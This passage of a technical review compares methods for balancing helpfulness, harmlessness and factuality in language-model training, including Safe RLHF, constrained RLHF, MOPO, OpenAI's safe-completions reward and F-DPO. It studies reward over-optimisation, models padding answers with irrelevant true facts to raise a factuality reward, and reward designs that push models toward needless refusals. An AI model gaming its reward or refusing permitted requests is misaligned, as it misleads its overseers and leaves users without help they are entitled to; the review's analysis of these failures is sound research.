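According to the crowdworkers' labels, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In head-to-head comparisons judged by people, the final model gained 364 Elo rating points on helpfulness and 238 on harmlessness. A 364-point lead means winning about 89% of the time. Some of these gains could come from the new prompts and labels rather than the multiplier.

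Two comparisons come closer to doing that. In the first, crowdworkers gave a single overall preference between answers from the first round, and the researchers trained on those labels with conventional RLHF. The model became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF.

In the second, they kept the two models but trained on $r - \nu C$ with fixed weights $\nu$ of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The three highest weights improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, and the two lowest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced models, but GPT-4's judgements still favoured Safe RLHF.

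The result seems to conflict with the theory, since a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier should lead to the same policy. One possible reason is that the search skipped some weights, such as those between 2 and 5. Another is that real training stops well short of the optimum, so the final policy depends on the path training took. A multiplier that changes during training can give safety more weight early and less later.

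### When the model already meets the limit

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reran Safe RLHF on a stronger model, Mistral-7B, with the original reward and cost models, and got a very different result. The helpfulness score rose from 2.33 to 5.02, but the share of harmless answers fell from 69.24% to 68.35%. The paper's own method, which rebalances the updates for the two objectives, reached 83.82% harmless answers and a helpfulness score of 7.48.

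Li and colleagues suspect that Mistral was already close to meeting the limit, so the multiplier fell quickly and safety training nearly stopped. Their figures support this. Mistral's average cost started at −1.78, well below zero, even though the cost model classed almost 31% of its answers as harmful. The multiplier may have worked as designed, in which case the problem was the choice of limit.

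### Limits at the point where a score stops helping

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to choose limits. Each score's target is its proxy point, the level at which over-optimisation of that score begins.

The researchers tested this on a small scale by training GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a real reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking or informing. In place of human judgement, they used an average of several other automatic measures of language quality and diversity. When they trained on either score alone, this average rose and then fell.

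The two scores are correlated, so the best target for one depends on the other. Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to the evaluation scores from many points in training and used its peak as the joint target. They then trained the policy to reach both targets while staying as close as possible to the original model. Each score had its own multiplier, which could become negative to bring the score back down if it overshot its target.

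This method finished with a higher evaluation score than a weighted sum given the same number of preliminary runs. It also held up better when training ran three times as long. Targets set 10% too low made the evaluation score level off early, and targets set 10% too high brought back over-optimisation. Targets chosen jointly did better than targets chosen for each score separately.

The main difficulty is the expense of finding a proxy point, which requires some access to the true measure of quality. For most developers, that means human ratings. The researchers shortened the search by adjusting the targets within a single run, but they tested this with only two scores and a narrow range of workable targets. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the method to a reward model based on a language model. It estimated the proxy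 point several times and kept the most conservative value, which lowers the risk of over-optimisation but may stop training too soon.

### Minimum win rates

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, bring limits to training on a fixed set of preference pairs. They argue that users cannot say what a weighting such as "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean. Their method, MOPO, maximises the chance of winning a comparison on one objective and sets a minimum chance for each of the others:

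$$\max_{\pi}\; p(\pi \succ \mu) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_k(\pi \succ \mu) \ge b_k$$

Here $\mu$ is the policy that supplied the competing answers, $p$ is the win rate on the main objective, and $q_k$ is the win rate on secondary objective $k$. A requirement that the model's answers win at least 60% of comparisons on harmlessness would be $b_k = 0.6$. The solution has a familiar form:

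$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{p(y \succ \mu) + \sum_k \lambda_k\,q_k(y \succ \mu)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is again a weighted sum, with multipliers in place of chosen weights. Win rates estimated from limited data may be too high, so in MOPO a pessimistic estimate of each secondary win rate must meet the minimum. MOPO computes this estimate by giving extra weight to answers that score poorly.

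The version that Agnihotri and colleagues ran on language models is less strict than the theory. Because suitable minimums are unknown in practice, the algorithm periodically resets each minimum to a fixed fraction of what the policy has just achieved. With a fraction of 0.9, a win rate of 60% gives a minimum of 54%, and if the policy falls to 54%, the next minimum is about 49%. The rule limits how fast a secondary objective can decline but doesn't hold the model to an outside safety standard.

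MOPO did better than the margin method MODPO in most tests. On the chat model OpenChat-3.5, it scored 0.43 for helpfulness and 0.41 for harmlessness, against 0.35 and 0.33 for MODPO. In summarisation, it scored 0.61 against 0.51 for avoiding hallucination, but almost the same for faithfulness to the source (0.49 against 0.48). The closest competitor, PARM, uses one reward model for all objectives. It scored 0.60 and 0.47 on the same two summarisation measures, and its differences from MOPO are within the variation between runs.

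### Helpfulness times safety

The second approach builds the condition into the reward for each answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to respond to risky requests. One model scores an answer's safety $s$ against a written policy, and another scores its helpfulness $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product $h \cdot s$.

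An answer can earn a high helpfulness score directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal clearly and offering useful alternatives. Clear or severe violations get a safety score of 0, and borderline ones get an intermediate score.

Compare a detailed harmful answer ($h = 1$, $s = 0$) with a poor but safe refusal ($h = 0.1$, $s = 1$):

| Rule | Harmful answer | Poor refusal | Higher reward |
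|---|---|---|---|
| $h + s$ | 1.0 | 1.1 | Refusal |
| $2h + s$ | 2.0 | 1.2 | Harmful answer |
| $h \cdot s$ | 0 | 0.1 | Refusal |
| $2h \cdot s$ | 0 | 0.2 | Refusal |

When the reward is a sum of scores, as in OpenAI's earlier rule-based rewards, doubling the weight on helpfulness reverses the order of the responses. When the reward is a product, multiplying any score by a positive constant doesn't change the order.

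The product depends on where the safety score reaches zero. If the safety model gave the harmful answer 0.2 instead of 0, its reward would be 0.2, twice that of the refusal. The product also allows trade-offs among borderline answers. An answer with $h = 1$ and $s = 0.5$ earns more than a fully safe one with $h = 0.4$. A refusal with no value to the user earns zero, the same as a harmful answer with $s = 0$. Counting indirect helpfulness breaks this tie, because a refusal that points the user to something useful then earns more than zero.

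### The controlled experiment and GPT-5

The older method trained models either to comply or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the weakness with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the more suspicious one. GPT-5 withheld the details even when the wording was neutral, and suggested safety standards and licensed professionals.

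For the controlled experiment, OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. It tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers per prompt. A reasoning model classified the user's intent and judged whether each answer was safe, then rated the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4. OpenAI ran the same test on o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5. Each entry in the table describes the model trained with safe-completions relative to the one trained with refusals.

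| User's intent | Controlled: safety | Controlled: helpfulness | GPT-5 against o3: safety | GPT-5 against o3: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | Similar | Over 1.0 higher | 10 points higher | Much higher |

Dual-use requests have legitimate uses but could also assist harm. Much of the gain on malicious requests follows from the rating scale. A bare refusal scores 1, safety advice scores 2, and useful alternatives score 3, so replacing a bare refusal with advice or alternatives raises the rating by at least a point. Users with legitimate reasons may well find those answers better, but the gain doesn't mean the model did more of what the user asked.

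OpenAI also had people compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing its safety policy. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal model. The safe-completion model won 53% of comparisons on helpfulness and lost 30%, with the rest tied. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers as safe, against 85% for o3, and GPT-5 won 56% of comparisons on helpfulness and lost 32%. These ratings could not have depended on how the automatic grader applied the policy, so their agreement with its results is reassuring.

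The controlled experiment is better evidence about the method than the comparison of GPT-5 with o3, because those two models also differ in architecture, data and general ability. But even the models in the controlled experiment differed in more than the reward. Before reinforcement learning, the safe-completion model learned from examples to choose between a direct answer, a restricted one and a refusal with alternatives. OpenAI had also rewritten its policy on illicit requests to focus on whether an answer would materially help someone cause harm. OpenAI didn't report a version that kept these examples and this policy but used a weighted sum as its reward, so it is unknown how much multiplying the scores contributed.

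### When the safety score is wrong

The product can put safety first only when the safety model detects the harm. In the earlier comparison of the harmful answer and the poor refusal, the safety model may sometimes give the harmful answer a score of 1 by mistake. The first column of figures in the table shows how often this must happen before the harmful answer earns more on average than the refusal. The second shows how often the model must mistakenly give a score of 0 to a complete and harmless answer ($h = 1$, $s = 1$) before the poor refusal earns more on average.

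| Rule | Missed harm needed to favour the harmful answer | False alarms needed to favour the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| $h \cdot s$ | Over 10% | Over 90% |
| $h + s$ | Over 10% | Over 90% |
| $2h + s$ | None | Never favoured |
| $h + 10s$ | Over 91% | Over 9% |

In this example, the product is exactly as vulnerable to missed harm as the equal-weight sum. A heavy weight on safety protects much better against missed harm, but it encourages refusals when as few as a tenth of harmless answers set off false alarms. A more helpful safe answer reduces the risk under both the product and the equal-weight sum. If the safe answer had a helpfulness of 0.8 instead of 0.1, the safety model would have to miss more than 80% of the harm before training favoured the harmful answer. Rewarding indirect helpfulness may therefore matter as much for safety as multiplying the scores.

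Under a limit, the detector's mistakes change how much harm the model may do. If the limit is 10% and the detector misses a fifth of harmful answers at random, the policy can produce 12.5% harmful answers and still appear to comply. Misses that follow a pattern are worse, because the multiplier adds no penalty to the kinds of harm the detector overlooks, so training will favour them.

False alarms can have a larger effect. If the detector flags 12% of answers whatever the policy does, the policy can never meet a 10% limit and the multiplier keeps rising. Practical systems therefore often cap the multiplier. Moskovitz and colleagues keep their multipliers within fixed bounds, and *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026), which trains agents other than language models, sets a maximum.

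Errors of this size are realistic. The cost model in Safe RLHF classified 95.6% of test answers correctly in the first round but only about 85% in the second and third. Later rounds included prompts that researchers had written to fool the model, which probably made the answers harder to judge.

### Rare but severe harm

A limit on the average harm score permits rare severe harm, because safe answers can offset it. Suppose a typical safe answer scores −2 and a harmful one scores 8. If the average can't exceed zero, up to a fifth of all answers can be harmful. If training lowers the score of safe answers to −4, that share rises to a third. One catastrophic answer with a score of 50 can be offset by 25 safe answers that score −2.

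Counting harmful answers, as in the 10% example, prevents safe answers from offsetting harmful ones but gives an insult the same weight as a weapon recipe. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) points to two newer alternatives. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on the average with a safety guarantee that must hold with high confidence, which protects against misjudging a model from too few samples. RAD (2026) constrains the distribution of costs, which can address the rare severe cases directly.

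The product doesn't let one answer's safety offset another's harm, but its lowest value is zero, so the worst possible answer gets the same reward as a useless one. If a catastrophic answer appears once in 1,000 responses, removing it can raise the average reward by at most 0.001. A developer who considers some harms far worse than others would need to allow negative rewards or block the most harmful answers separately.

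In OpenAI's tests, the remaining failures were still milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the human evaluation of the controlled pair, safe-completions reduced the share of clearly unsafe answers by a third. Training models to leave out operational detail would have this effect whether the reward was a product or a sum.

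### A ceiling on being both safe and helpful

Limits and products are both ways to choose among answers the model can already produce. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* that the prompts restrict what this choice can achieve. A plainly dangerous request leaves little room for an answer that is both safe and helpful, and the model learns little about safety from a harmless one.

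To test this, they sampled 16, 32 or 64 answers to each prompt. If good answers were merely rare, more sampling should have found them. But on safety prompts, more than 30% of answers received the lowest helpfulness score at every sample size. On ordinary prompts, the share of answers with top scores changed by less than 2%.

They then trained a Llama-3 model on preference pairs chosen from these samples, using safety and helpfulness prompts together. Helpfulness is the share of comparisons won, and the starting model scores 50%.

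| Training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Safety data only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness data only | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| Both, 16 samples per prompt | 99.5% | 54.4% |
| Both, 32 samples | 99.6% | 53.0% |
| Both, 64 samples | 99.4% | 54.3% |

Using four times as many samples made no difference. Training on both kinds of data did improve safety and helpfulness together, so the two objectives are not in direct opposition. But the win rate levelled off at about 54%, below the 68% that helpfulness training reached alone. When the researchers trained on one objective after the other, the win rate fell from 39.6% with 16 samples to 34.4% with 32, then rose to 46.4% with 64.

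Their remedy, MORA, rewrites the prompts. A language model merges a prompt that tends to produce unhelpful refusals with a different kind of request, so a good answer must help with one part and stay safe on the other. MORA keeps the rewritten prompts that draw both safe and unsafe answers, then trains the model to prefer the most helpful safe answer to the least helpful unsafe one. Huang and colleagues report a 4.6% average improvement when training on the objectives together, and gains of 5% to 12.4% on individual objectives when training on them in sequence, with more than 97% of answers harmless.

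However, sampling from one model cannot establish that the prompt sets the ceiling, because a model that has learned to refuse in a single sentence may produce 64 short refusals in 64 samples. In OpenAI's controlled experiment, a change in safety training raised helpfulness on malicious requests by more than a point out of 4 while safety stayed about the same. Some of the ceiling therefore probably comes from the model's learned behavior and from how the raters define helpfulness, both of which can change while the prompts stay the same.

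## Factuality scores used to relabel preference pairs

A factuality score can also choose or correct the winner of each preference pair, with little or no change to the DPO loss. In three studies, models trained this way usually made fewer false claims than models given ordinary preference training. The gains were much smaller in the comparisons that best isolate the score's effect, and some models lost fluency or helpfulness.

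### Splitting answers into claims

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, therefore score each statement separately. A language model splits the answer into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and a second model checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia. The score is

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } y \text{ that the source supports}}{\text{number of claims in } y}$$

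The sentence "Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris in 1951" contains two claims. The city is right and the year is wrong, so the sentence scores 0.5. When people checked the claims, at about $4 per biography, the 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58%.

The score counts every claim equally, regardless of importance, and does not penalize omissions. A biography with 20 true claims and 5 false ones scores 80%, but cutting it down to 5 true claims would raise the score to 100%. The number of true claims therefore matters as much as the score when judging a trained model.

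### Pairs chosen by factuality alone

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues used factuality scores to build preference pairs without human judges. They had a small Llama model write 10 biographies of each person in the training set and scored them all. In each of the 45 pairs per person, they marked the higher-scoring biography as preferred, and they dropped ties. They did the same with answers to medical questions, then trained the model with ordinary DPO.

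They also tried a score that needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?", and the model answered it 20 times. If 70% of the answers were 1955 and 30% were 1953, the claim's score was either the largest share, 0.7, or the expected confidence, $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. This works to the extent that the model's answers are more consistent when they are correct.

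The table gives results from the version Tian and colleagues published in 2024. All the models are based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, including Llama-2-Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF. The confidence row uses the largest share.

| Training | Biographies: true / false claims | Biographies: share false | Medical: true / false claims | Medical: share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 13.5 / 6.5 | 31.3% | 10.7 / 6.2 | 37.3% |
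| Llama-2-Chat | 21.4 / 6.3 | 22.6% | 9.6 / 6.7 | 38.1% |
| Factuality pairs, scored against Wikipedia | 19.3 / 2.8 | 12.0% | 13.3 / 3.0 | 19.1% |
| Factuality pairs, scored by confidence | 11.7 / 3.5 | 21.7% | 12.9 / 5.3 | 29.4% |
| Llama-2-Chat, then Wikipedia-scored pairs | 20.0 / 4.4 | 17.9% | 11.9 / 6.2 | 33.3% |

The model trained on Wikipedia-scored pairs had a 47% lower share of false claims than Llama-2-Chat in biographies and a 50% lower share in medical answers. (The paper's abstract gives 53% for biographies, which doesn't match its results table.) But that model was trained only on the kind of task in the test, while Llama-2-Chat is a general assistant. The last row is a better test of adding factuality to preference training, because that training started from the chat model. It reduced the share of false claims by only 21% in biographies and 13% in medical answers.

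Human checks also found an improvement, so it was not just an artefact of the scorer. In the 2023 version, Tian and colleagues asked people to check answers from a model based on the first Llama. They found that the accuracy of its biographies rose from 58% to 85%, about the same gain as FActScore showed. For medical answers, the human count rose by 18 points and FActScore by 27, so FActScore overstated that gain.

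GPT-4 judged the Wikipedia-trained model more fluent than the supervised one in only 33 of 100 cases, and it often found the earlier version's answers less conversational. The model trained on its own confidence won 75 of 100 fluency comparisons, but its biographies contained fewer true claims than the supervised model's.

A winning answer can still contain false sentences, and DPO makes those more likely along with the true ones. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training only on the true sentences in the winning answer and the false ones in the losing answer.

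### FLAME: separate pairs for factual questions

Factuality pairs alone don't teach a model to write a good story or follow complicated instructions. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) combined them with ordinary preference pairs and used the factuality pairs only for prompts that ask for facts.

In a preliminary experiment, the source of the answers mattered as well as the labels. Biographies that Llama-2-7B wrote with retrieved Wikipedia passages had a FActScore of 55.4%, compared with 39.1% without them. But when the researchers trained the model to prefer the biographies written with retrieval to those written without it, its score fell to 23.5%. The researchers attributed this to the preferred biographies containing facts the model had never learned, which taught it to make claims beyond its knowledge. Training it instead on pairs of its own biographies, ranked by FActScore, raised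 the score to 41.6%.

In the main experiment, Llama-2-70B was trained on 3,200 human demonstrations, then with DPO on pairs of responses that the model itself had ranked by how well they followed instructions. This ordinary preference training raised the number of false claims per biography from 26.8 to 35.0. True claims also rose, from 21.1 to 24.6, because the biographies became about 22% longer.

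FLAME changes both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. In fine-tuning, it replaces human answers with the untuned model's answers when the instruction calls for facts. In DPO, it adds pairs made from the most and least factual of several sampled answers, but drops a pair if the two differ by more than 0.5 on a five-point instruction-following scale. In the table, the win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins against the ordinary DPO model on general instructions, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

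| Demonstrations | Preference pairs | Win rate | FActScore, biographies | True / false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 27.1% | 44.7% | 21.1 / 26.8 |
| Human | Ordinary | 50.0% | 42.3% | 24.6 / 35.0 |
| Human | Factuality | 40.8% | 47.1% | 19.8 / 23.9 |
| Human | Both | 51.7% | 44.9% | 23.7 / 30.3 |
| FLAME | None | 29.1% | 49.5% | 19.9 / 19.5 |
| FLAME | Ordinary | 50.4% | 46.3% | 24.0 / 28.7 |
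| FLAME | Both | 51.2% | 47.9% | 25.9 / 28.5 |

Factuality pairs alone made the model more accurate but worse at following instructions. Using both kinds of pairs kept the win rate and recovered some accuracy. Much of the gain came from the new demonstrations, which raised FActScore by 4 points under ordinary DPO. The factuality pairs added another 1.6. Even with the full method, preference training increased the number of false claims per biography from 19.5 to 28.5.

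Restricting the factuality pairs to factual prompts protected helpfulness. When Lin and colleagues applied them to every prompt, FActScore rose by nearly 2 points, but the win rate dropped from 51.7% to 46.8%. The restriction also limited the loss of detail, as the factuality pairs made biographies about 7% shorter but did not change the length of answers to general instructions. In one example, the model wrote less about a little-known actress and made fewer errors.

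The fact-checker used to choose the pairs was not very accurate. Its ranking of answers by number of errors correlated only 0.34 with human annotations, so many labels were probably wrong.

### F-DPO: flipping the winner

In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) corrected existing preference pairs. They had GPT-4o-mini label answers from Skywork, a public preference dataset, as factual ($h = 0$) or hallucinated ($h = 1$). They also had a model write false versions of correct answers. Of the 45,000 pairs in the final set, 20,000 had one factual answer, 15,000 had two, and 10,000 had none.

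If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, their method, F-DPO, swaps the two. It then trains on the loss

$$L_{\text{F-DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho_\pi(x,y^+)}{\rho_\pi(x,y^-)} - \beta\lambda\,(h^- - h^+)\right)\right]$$

where $y^+$ is the winner after any swap, and $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the labels of the winner and loser. The difference $h^- - h^+$ is 1 if only the winner is factual and 0 otherwise, in which case the loss is ordinary DPO. The extra term works like MODPO's margin with a yes-or-no metric and a weight of $\beta\lambda$.

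Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and annotators prefer "Sydney, its largest and most iconic city" to "Canberra". The Sydney answer has $h = 1$ and the Canberra answer has $h = 0$, so F-DPO makes Canberra the winner. With $\lambda = 100$ and $\beta = 0.1$ (the value of $\beta$ used in FLAME), the margin is 10. The log-ratio is 0 at the start of training, so the push towards the winner is $\sigma(10)$, or almost 1.

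The table compares this with using either part alone. "Push" is the slope of the loss, as in the analysis of MODPO. The last three columns show hallucination rates, here the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Training | Answer favoured | Initial push | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Sydney | 0.50 | 8.0% | 29.0% | 9.2% |
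| Flip only | Canberra | 0.50 | 3.6% | 26.0% | 6.4% |
| Margin only | Sydney | 0.00005 | 3.2% | 23.4% | 8.8% |
| Flip and margin | Canberra | 0.99995 | 0.8% | 15.4% | 6.8% |

Without the flip, the margin is −10 and the pair has almost no effect. The margin alone can therefore help by reducing the effect of misleading labels and strengthening pairs whose factual answer was already preferred. The margin also keeps the push strong later in training. Once the term $\beta \log(\rho_\pi(x,y^+)/\rho_\pi(x,y^-))$ reaches 5, the push is 0.007 with the flip alone and 0.99 with both the flip and the margin.

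The researchers chose $\lambda = 100$ after trying values from 0 to 100. Results improved across the range, with diminishing returns above 100. The formula may explain this pattern, because at $\beta = 0.1$ the initial push is already 0.88 at $\lambda = 20$ and 0.99 at $\lambda = 50$, and it can never exceed 1. The charts of these trials show factuality and the gap between winners and losers, but not helpfulness. Chaduvula and colleagues warn that a larger penalty could suppress helpfulness and style.

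### What flipping does to the weight

If 98% of people prefer the false answer, a weighted sum ranks the factual one higher only if the weight on factuality is above $\log(0.98/0.02)$, or about 3.9. Flipping the preference label ranks the factual answer higher however large the majority against it, as if the weight were infinite. When both answers have the same factuality label, the ranking depends only on preference.

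This makes the threshold for a "hallucinated" label very important. An answer with one small error loses to an error-free answer that people dislike, yet it has no advantage over an answer with ten errors. If people prefer the answer with ten errors, DPO trains the model towards it. GPT-4o-mini's instructions also counted vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated. That discourages the accurate but empty answers that FActScore can reward, but it means the factuality label partly measures helpfulness.

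Giving factuality infinite weight in the labels does not produce a policy that always puts truth first, because training changes the model by a limited amount and the balance also depends on how many pairs differ in factuality. The F-DPO researchers chose a mix in which 44% of pairs do. FLAME gives factuality less influence within a pair, since it discards pairs with a large gap in instruction-following. Lin and colleagues also tried a finite weight, ranking answers by the instruction-following score plus five times the factuality score. This gave a FActScore of 45.1% and a win rate of 50.1%, close to the 44.9% and 51.7% from the usual pairs.

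### Results on seven models

Chaduvula and colleagues tested F-DPO on seven open instruction-tuned models. The first three numeric columns show hallucination rates on held-out prompts from the same source as the training data. The last three show results on AlpacaEval's 805 general prompts.

| Model | Held-out: before | Held-out: DPO | Held-out: F-DPO | AlpacaEval: before | AlpacaEval: DPO | AlpacaEval: F-DPO |
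|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% |

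On the held-out prompts, F-DPO beat standard DPO on all seven models and the starting model on six. The paper's headline result, a fall from 0.424 to 0.084 on Qwen3-8B, compares F-DPO with the starting model. Standard DPO alone lowered the rate to 0.302, so F-DPO's changes account for a 3.6-fold fall, not a fivefold one.

Standard DPO increased hallucination on five models. But the researchers rebalanced the pairs by factuality before flipping them, so the DPO baseline may have trained on a different share of misleading labels than the original data had.

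The gains mostly disappeared on AlpacaEval. F-DPO still beat standard DPO on six models, but most rates were within about a point of the starting model's. Qwen3-8B, which had improved most on the held-out prompts, did slightly worse than before training.

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the results, so the models may have learned its particular standards. Its scores correlated at 0.8 with human ratings on a sample, but they didn't measure factuality alone. In one example, it gave a reply 1 out of 10 for encouraging someone to break an agency's encryption, although the reply made hardly any factual claims, and it gave a partial refusal from the F-DPO model 9.

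TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because they need no judge. On Qwen2.5-14B, the share of questions where the model gave the correct option the highest probability rose from 50.0% to 58.5% with F-DPO and fell to 47.2% with standard DPO. This suggests that F-DPO's gain in truthfulness is real, at least when the model chooses between given answers.

F-DPO caused little loss of helpfulness, according to the same GPT-4o-mini judge. On the held-out prompts, it was more helpful than standard DPO on all seven models. On AlpacaEval, helpfulness stayed about the same or rose for six models. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 8.21 to 8.00 out of 10, and the share of inadequate answers rose from 3% to 6%.

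## Fact-checking rewards for long answers

Developers choose or flip preference pairs before training starts, so the labels can't be adjusted for errors that appear as the model changes. Two designs from 2025 instead check the answers that the model writes during training. One adds up scores for factual precision, amount of detail and quality as rated by a judge. The other gives an answer 1 point if retrieved documents contradict nothing in it, and 0 otherwise. Both greatly reduced false claims, but the only direct comparison left out the part of the first design that protects helpfulness.

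Both designs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each one. It makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Using this average means GRPO does not need a second network to predict the expected score.

### A fact-checker fast enough for training

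*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) begins by showing that two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, were less factual than their counterparts without such reasoning. On six sets of questions that call for long answers, DeepSeek-R1's share of supported claims was 10 percentage points lower than DeepSeek-V3's, and QwQ-32B's was 13 points lower than Qwen-2.5-32B's. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code had neglected factual accuracy.

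Their fact-checker was VeriScore. Like FActScore, it splits an answer into claims, but it extracts only those that a search could verify and checks them against Google results instead of Wikipedia alone. The original program took about two minutes per answer, far too long for training that needs a score for every sampled answer. The researchers cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, with 32 GPUs for the models that extract and check claims.

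### Precision, detail and quality

The reward for a correctly formatted answer is

$$R(x,y) = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,J(x,y)$$

where $T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ the number that the search supports. $J$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's own answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the value of detail and quality. Output in the wrong format gets −1.

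Precision has a weight of 1, so the other weights can be converted into points of precision. At $\mu = 0.1$, winning the judge's comparison is worth 10 percentage points of precision. Going from 30 to 60 supported claims is worth about 0.7 points at $\lambda = 0.01$ and about 7 points at $\lambda = 0.1$.

The extra 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also favours longer answers. An answer whose only claim is true scores 0.5 on the first term. Ten true claims score 0.91 and 50 score 0.98.

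Chen, Kulikov and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained it to imitate the most factual of its own sampled answers to 3,000 prompts, then ran GRPO on another 4,000 prompts with four answers each. The table gives averages over the six test sets. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Terms in the reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
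|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, quality | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that a reward for precision alone leads to short answers with little detail. But in this test it raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0, perhaps partly because of the extra 1 in the denominator. The problem was instead that answers included irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, a model asked to identify Leon Wildes called him an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the detail term improved both factual measures but lowered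 the win rate further, because the model added more true statements that had little to do with the question.

The quality term brought the win rate back above 50% but lowered precision by 1.6 points. The researchers chose this version, with $\lambda = 0$, as their main model, so the headline results for the three-part reward use only two of its parts. The researchers consider $\lambda = 0.01$ equally reasonable for anyone who wants more detail and can accept some loosely related information.

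A weight of 0.1 on quality would not stop every digression. Suppose a relevant answer has 20 supported claims and 5 unsupported ones, and wins the judge's comparison. Its reward is 0.77 + 0.1 = 0.87. An answer that lists 50 correct but irrelevant facts loses the comparison and still gets a reward of 0.98. The quality weight would have to exceed 0.21 for the relevant answer to score higher. The win rate of 54.4% suggests that such extreme digressions were rare among the sampled answers.

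The quality term also explains most of the main model's advantage over DPO in win rate. DPO, trained on pairs chosen for the largest gap in precision, reached a precision of 67.8% but a win rate of only 37.8%. GRPO with the precision term alone did somewhat better, at 69.7% and 43.5%. Of the 16.6-point difference in win rate between DPO and the main model, about 6 points came with the switch to GRPO and 11 with the addition of the quality term. A developer who credited the whole difference to checking answers during training would overestimate the value of that checking.

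The starting model judged answer quality during training and GPT-4o judged it in the evaluation, so the gain in quality doesn't depend on a single judge. The evaluation measured factuality with the original VeriScore, using different models than in training to extract and check claims. This gives some protection against the training checker's errors but not against weaknesses in VeriScore's method, and nobody checked the claims by hand.

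### A single contradiction scores zero

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, replaced the sum with a yes-or-no score, the binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR):

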